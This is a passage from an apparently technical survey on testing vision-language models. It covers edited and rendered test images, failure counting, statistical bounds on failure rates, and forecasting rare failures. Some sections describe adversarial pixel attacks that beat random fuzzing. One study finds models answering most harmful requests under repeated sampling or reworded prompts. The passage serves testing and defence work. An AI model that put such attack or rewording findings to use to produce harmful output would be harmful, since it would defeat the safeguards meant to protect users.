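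| Put glasses on a dog | InstP2P | 4.2 | 1.2% to 1.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the new edits are about as effective as the old ones and complement them. The fault rates alone are weak evidence for this. The highest rate came from an older method that almost never produced the requested snow, so some other change to the pictures must have caused the faults. InstP2P preserved the picture far better and caused far fewer faults when it added glasses than when it changed the background. Some of the other faults may be correct responses to a dog that no longer looks like the same breed.

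Automatic measures couldn't replace the students' ratings. CLIP scored the clothing edits by LLaVA, CogVLM and GPT-4V at 0.49 each for making the requested change, although the students' scores ranged from 1.4 to 2.3.

Image editors have improved since then. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars. A jury of three VLMs accepted 94.8% of the edits by Qwen's image editor and 90.2% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 26.3% for the best library of hand-written effects.

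The hand-written effects kept the scene intact but looked false, whereas most rejections of Qwen's edits, and 74% of those of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, were solely because the scene had changed. These rejections made up about 3.5% of all judgements for Qwen and 10.5% for OpenAI. Changing the scene is the more serious fault in a test of VLMs, because removing a pedestrian can change the answer to a question, while a fake-looking raindrop rarely does.

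Ruck and colleagues did not have people check the judges' verdicts, and the judges disagreed considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 43.8% of the altered pictures, while the other two judges accepted more than 70%. Gemini may have detected signs of editing that the others missed, since it accepted 99.4% of real photographs taken in bad weather. The jury's ranking of the methods is therefore more trustworthy than its acceptance rates.

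Other recent work edits a picture so that a particular wrong answer becomes right. *DreamRealm* (2026) starts with an answer the model has hallucinated and has an image generator add the missing evidence. For example, if the picture shows a cup on a table but the model answers "a book" when asked "What is on the table?", the generator would replace the cup with a book. The system requires the hallucinated answer to be wrong for the old picture and right for the new one, and separately checks that the edit is small and plausible. Such pairs of pictures can expose a model that gives the same answer regardless of the picture, a failure that VLTest misses.

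Such edits are cheap. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), Qwen-Image-3.0 completed 4,396 of 5,079 attempted edits (86.6%) for about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.13 yuan per attempt. But its output is always 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so even a small edit can change the token grid. As with SAMF's extended backgrounds, the tester needs to compare the edited image with a version of the original at the same size.

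### Whether the failures recur on real photographs

ISU-Test uses its rendered scenes without editing them. In early trials, image editors meant to make the scenes more realistic sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera, which would have made the known answers unreliable.

To check the results against reality, they recreated 53 rendered scenes in a real car, with three volunteers and a doll for the baby. They chose the scenes at random from those ISU-Flash had passed and those it had failed. Three people who hadn't worked on the tool confirmed that every recreation matched its rendered scene. ISU-Flash then labelled both versions of each scene, and for 89% of the labels it was either right on both or wrong on both.

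The developers conclude that failures in simulation largely carry over to real scenes, but this agreement rate can't establish that. Suppose a system labels 94% of features correctly in each set of pictures, and its mistakes in one set have nothing to do with its mistakes in the other. The expected agreement is

0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7%

Almost all of the agreement between rendered scenes and the matching photographs comes from labels that are right on both. The useful figure would be the share of wrong labels on rendered scenes that are also wrong on the photographs.

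*BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) also recreated rendered scenes, in this case 80 chessboards with one to eight pieces, using real boards and pieces. For six of eight VLMs, the average counts on rendered and real boards correlated above 0.99. This result is also weaker than it sounds, because a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise together. If a model counted every rendered board correctly but missed one piece on every real board with six or more, the correlation would still be 0.99.

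RealityBench has better evidence that rendered tests can show which models are stronger. Perrault and colleagues asked 22 models three kinds of question about rendered scenes and real photographs: the reading on a tape measure, the visible side of a car and the severity of damage. These are the scores of three of the models:

| Model | Tape, rendered / real | Side of car, rendered / real | Damage, rendered / real |
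|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% / 35% | 100% / 96% | 63% / 56% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 36% / 33% | 87% / 89% | 51% / 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30% / 44% | 96% / 95% | 42% / 42% |

Across the 22 models, the rank correlation between rendered and real scores was 0.68 for the tape, 0.79 for the side of the car and 0.63 for damage. The order of difficulty was broadly the same, with the tape hardest in both. But the photographs weren't recreations of the rendered scenes, so the study can't show whether a particular failure would recur in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the tape show that a single model's rendered score can be a poor predictor of its score on photographs.

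Artificial pictures can make models look worse than they are. In *What's in Common?* (2025), models generally found synthetic scenes harder than real ones, possibly because the scenes included oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) compared real photographs with fully generated pictures illustrating the same 100 facts. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B scored 78% on the photographs, 55% on pictures from an older Gemini image model and 76% on pictures from a newer one.

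Rendering is usually safer for questions about position, number or direction, because an image editor can change these by accident. Editing is better suited to weather, backgrounds and other conditions that are hard to model in 3D, provided someone checks that the correct answer hasn't changed. Testers can also combine rendering with a small number of photographs. Recreating ISU-Test's 53 scenes took up to six hours, or about seven minutes each, so a team could realistically rebuild and photograph a sample of its rendered failures and count how many recur. It should rebuild some of the passes too, because if the model also fails on those, the photographs may simply be harder.

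## What a count of failures shows

Before a team uses a real car to recreate failures it found in rendered images, it has to decide which ones are repeats. The same problem arises in fuzzing ordinary software, because one bug can crash a program on thousands of mutated files.

### Grouping crashes

When a program crashes, a debugging tool can record the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and shows which called which. For a crash in an image decoder, the list might start with read_palette, decode_png and load_image. The fuzzer groups crashes whose traces start with the same few names, so 4,000 crashing files may fall into three groups.

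The groups only roughly correspond to bugs. One bug may produce two groups if the program can reach the faulty function by two routes, and two bugs in the same function may share a group. Corrupted memory can also crash the program much later, in a function with no bug. Programmers can check a group by fixing the suspected bug and running all the saved files again. The files that no longer crash the program probably all triggered that bug.

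A wrong answer has no such trace to show where the model went wrong, because a VLM that calls brown donuts yellow runs the same functions as one that answers correctly. A tester can record the activations, but then has to decide which of millions of numbers matter.

### Counting wrong answers

A count of failures can grow quickly. Duan and colleagues report that VLTest found 85,390 attributed joint failures, which need both the image change and the text change. They used 100 seeds for each of six combinations of model and task, an average of 142 failures per seed.

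The total number of failures depends heavily on how many tests are run. VLTest ran 1,000 joint tests per seed, but it had up to 500 pictures and 500 texts to combine, or 250,000 possible pairs. With 10,000 joint tests per seed and the same failure rate, the total would be about 850,000, although the models would be no worse. The number of seeds with at least one joint failure could rise by only 11, because VLTest already found one on 98.2% of the seeds, or about 589 of the 600.

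Counting affected seeds also narrows the gap between VLTest and random pairing without filters. VLTest found about twice as many joint failures, but it affected only 16% more seeds (98.2% compared with 84.7%). However, a seed that fails once in 1,000 tests counts the same as one that fails 900 times, and the seed count can't show whether two seeds fail for the same reason.

People can also sort the failures by type. Two of the VLTest researchers did this for 180 joint failures, 60 from each task.

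| Type of error | Captions | Statements | Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching a property to the wrong thing | 24 | 9 | 19 | 52 |
| Position or relationship | 17 | 15 | 14 | 46 |
| Number or scope, such as "all" | 4 | 26 | 4 | 34 |
| Linking a word to what it refers to | 11 | 6 | 12 | 29 |
| Fine category or part | 4 | 4 | 11 | 19 |

These types help a developer choose what to work on, but they describe the mistakes rather than their causes. The totals also weight each task equally. If the sample is weighted by the number of failures in each task, the share of errors of number or scope falls from 19% to 15%.

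Aghababaeyan and colleagues automated the sorting by clustering errors to estimate the number of faults. They grouped one digit classifier's 9,270 errors into 85 clusters, and the other models had between 137 and 187 clusters. These numbers depend partly on the clustering settings, which they chose by comparing how well separated the clusters were.

They then tested whether the clusters had distinct causes, much as a programmer tests a fix. For each of the ten largest clusters in two CIFAR-10 classifiers, they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of the cluster's images. They then tested it on the other 15%, all of which the original network had got wrong.

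| Network | Correct on the rest of the cluster | Correct on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The gap of about 39 percentage points is good evidence that the images in a cluster have something in common. The clusters don't represent fully separate faults, though, because retraining on one also corrected more than a quarter of the images in the others. Some of those corrections may have come from retraining itself, which can change a network's mistakes even without new data.

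Changing one suspected cause while holding everything else constant gives stronger evidence of what triggers an error. Lin and colleagues fixed 300 errors by changing only the layout, so those errors have a known trigger, although they may still need more than one repair.

### When every test passes

A run with no failures can still put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N tests all pass is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

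(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

By the rule of three, if N independent random tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N. The bound is about 1% after 300 passes and about 0.1% after 3,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes the general form, the binomial tail bound, which also covers runs with failures. One failure in N tests raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

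The bound applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. Testing 3,000 images drawn at random from a company's user uploads gives a bound for similar uploads, while testing 3,000 mutations of one phone photograph gives a bound only for that fuzzer's mutations of that photograph. Testing 30 mutations of each of 100 photographs falls between these cases. If some photographs are much more prone to failure than others, the 3,000 tests aren't independent draws from the users' images. In the extreme case, all 30 versions of a photograph pass or fail together, so the tester has only 100 independent results and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

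The bound also depends on the test oracle. If the oracle misses half of all wrong answers, 3,000 apparent passes support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Even a correct bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million questions a day.

### Failure types that haven't appeared yet

After finding some failures, testers often want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. They can estimate this with the Good-Turing method, which counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes in the Second World War.

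Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method to fuzzing by way of ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In his version, a test input is like an animal caught in the survey, and its species might be the path it takes through the program or the bug it triggers. The estimate is

chance of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tests

If 12 failure types have each appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about 12/10,000, or 0.0012. This estimate comes from treating each test in turn as if it were the next one. Only 12 of the 10,000 tests revealed a type that the other 9,999 did not.

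The estimate is less certain than its two significant figures suggest. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general limit on its error:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

where γ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. For 10,000 tests and γ = 0.05, this comes to 0.051, so the guarantee allows a true chance as high as 5%. The limit has to hold for every possible distribution and the actual error is usually much smaller, but a tester shouldn't treat 0.0012 as an upper bound.

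For a VLM, the result also depends on how the tester defines a type. None of the five broad types that Duan and colleagues used appeared only once in the sample of 180, so the estimated chance of a new type is zero. If every distinct failing input were its own type, each would appear once and the estimate would equal the failure rate.

Feedback creates a more serious problem, because Good-Turing estimation assumes that every test comes from the same distribution, and a coverage-guided fuzzer changes its distribution whenever it adds to its corpus. In the toy image parser, the chance of a crash rises from 1 in 328 million to about 1 in 25,600 once the fuzzer mutates a file that passes the outer check, an increase no one could have predicted from the early runs.

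Böhme's first experiments, which fuzzed six programs for a total of 8.2 months, suggested that the estimates were reasonably accurate despite this feedback. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk in feedback-guided fuzzing. A tester who relied on these estimators might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

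Without feedback, the standard formula usually errs in the other direction, because one input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code together and the formula counts each of them. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test raises the number of pieces seen once from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece, which gives 3/100. On real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of the standard estimator's. The same correction would help a VLM tester who assigns several failure types to one answer.

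Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address another common problem, which is that testers check the estimate repeatedly and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% bound is valid at one time chosen in advance, and frequent checking gives it many chances to be wrong. Their method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new failure type has fallen below a limit u. After each test, the bettor's money is multiplied by

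1 + λ × (u − new)

where "new" is 1 if the test revealed a new type and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount, the tester can stop with 95% confidence. With u = 0.1 and λ = 1, each test that reveals nothing new multiplies the money by 1.1, so 32 such tests in a row are enough. A new type cuts the money to a tenth. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, since new types are common early on.

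Li and colleagues tried this on recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new failure type was below 10%. One version used a cheap automatic judge for most sessions and reduced the number of careful labels to 896, but it needed 8,943 sessions.

Their method also lets testers choose inputs adaptively, as long as they know how much more or less often each kind of input appears in testing than in use. Suppose one in 32 of the images users send is at a rounding threshold, but a tester draws half the test images from there. A new failure type at a threshold then counts as 1/16 of a discovery, because those images are 1/16 as common in use as in testing. This ratio has to stay below a fixed limit for every kind of image, so the tester can't ignore any kind that users send. A coverage-guided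 fuzzer usually can't meet these conditions, because nobody knows how often users would send the files it creates.

### Random changes and worst-case changes

An attacker doesn't have to draw images from the tester's distribution. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good-Turing guarantee to attackers whose resources are similar to or less than the tester's and whose fuzzer is no more efficient. An attacker who can calculate the most harmful change to each pixel is well outside that limit.

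A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of an image's d colour values, with the weights in a list w, and a change δ has total length ε. The score changes by

w · δ = ‖w‖ × ε × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the weights. The worst change points directly against the weights, so it lowers the score by ‖w‖ε. For a random direction, the average of cos²θ is 1/d, because the squared cosines for any d perpendicular directions add up to 1. The typical effect is therefore ‖w‖ε/√d, or 1/√d of the worst effect.

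A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If the worst change lowers the right answer's lead from 2.0 to zero, a random change of the same length typically moves it by 2.0/388, or about 0.005. The most harmful of a million random changes would usually lower it by only about 0.025. The phone photograph has 2.2 million values after Qwen3-VL resizes it, which raises the factor from 388 to about 1,480.

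A real network isn't linear, but it behaves roughly like this for small changes. Published experiments support the direction of the result. Guided search beat random changes in Odena and Goodfellow's tests of digit classifiers and in Yang and colleagues' comparison, and the attack on VLMs in *Chameleon* succeeded far more often when it revised the image according to the model's replies. None of these experiments compared random and worst-case changes of exactly equal length, so they don't confirm the factor of 388.

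VLTest's fixed order found more confirmed image failures than SINVAD's guided search. This doesn't contradict the 1/√d rule, because the rule applies to small changes in random directions and neither method made those. It doesn't apply to edits that replace whole patches of colour and texture, or to rotation and resampling, which change many pixels in a coordinated way. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, severe upsampling likewise lowered Qwen3-VL's scores far more than severe random noise did.

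A model can therefore pass millions of tests in which a fuzzer adds random noise to an image's pixels, yet fail when an attacker makes a much smaller change to the same image. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that optimised attacks, by contrast, can find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them. These attacks can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place.

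### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues try to predict failures in normal use that are too rare to appear in testing. They start from the fact that a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that passes once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer, and this chance is more informative than a pass or a fail.

They measure the chance for each test question and look at how the highest value grows as the number of questions increases. In their model, if the chance is written as 10^(−x), then x shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds:

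| Number of questions | x | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes in that experiment, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many questions as the test set, but the experiments didn't include a change in the kinds of question users ask.

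Measuring such small chances by repeated sampling is expensive. A failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in 500 samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples by altering the model's activations so that harmful answers become more common. They then give each answer a weight:

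weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000. About 100 of the 500 samples will contain the answer, and the weighted average will be 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate.

Angell and colleagues also show that one safe answer can be weak evidence that a model is safe. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74.0% of them at least once. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast therefore needs many versions of each question.

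Both studies tested text models, and Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the weights. A tester could apply the same idea to an open VLM by measuring the probability of a wrong answer for each image. However, both methods can miss a separate cause of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can collapse if the altered model rarely produces some of the original model's failures.

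*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a similar problem with forecasts. If a special condition affects one input in 100,000, a set of 1,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of including an affected input, but a million uses would include about ten. The image pathway has many such conditions. Trends in a model's confidence on ordinary photographs would not have revealed that a one-pixel image could stop a vLLM server.

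### Patching and retraining

A programmer can repair the one-pixel crash by making vLLM catch the error and reject the request. They can check the repair by running the saved image again, and add a permanent test to detect the bug if it returns. The repair leaves most of the program unchanged, so earlier test results for the JPEG decoder remain valid. Patches can be incomplete, as vLLM's first repair of the leaked memory address was, but programmers can search the code for the places they missed.

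Retraining changes weights that the network uses for many other images. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, a network retrained on part of a cluster still got about a third of the cluster's held-out images wrong. Retraining also changed its results on images in other clusters, and the known changes there were improvements. But Yang and colleagues found that retraining on one kind of failure could make another kind worse and lower accuracy on ordinary images.

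A team that retrains a VLM therefore has to repeat its old tests, including those that passed. The team can't apply the rule of three to 3,000 passes from the previous version to bound the new model's failure rate, because those passes came from a different network. Repeating VLTest's four-cell cases can reveal whether the retrained model has learned to handle the combination but now fails on one of the simpler versions.

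The difference also affects the estimate of failures still to come. Li and colleagues let developers treat a failure as already known if an existing fix would handle it. A developer can often tell whether a patch would handle a failure by reading the code and running the saved inputs. After retraining, the developer needs new examples of the same failure to find out how many the model still gets wrong.
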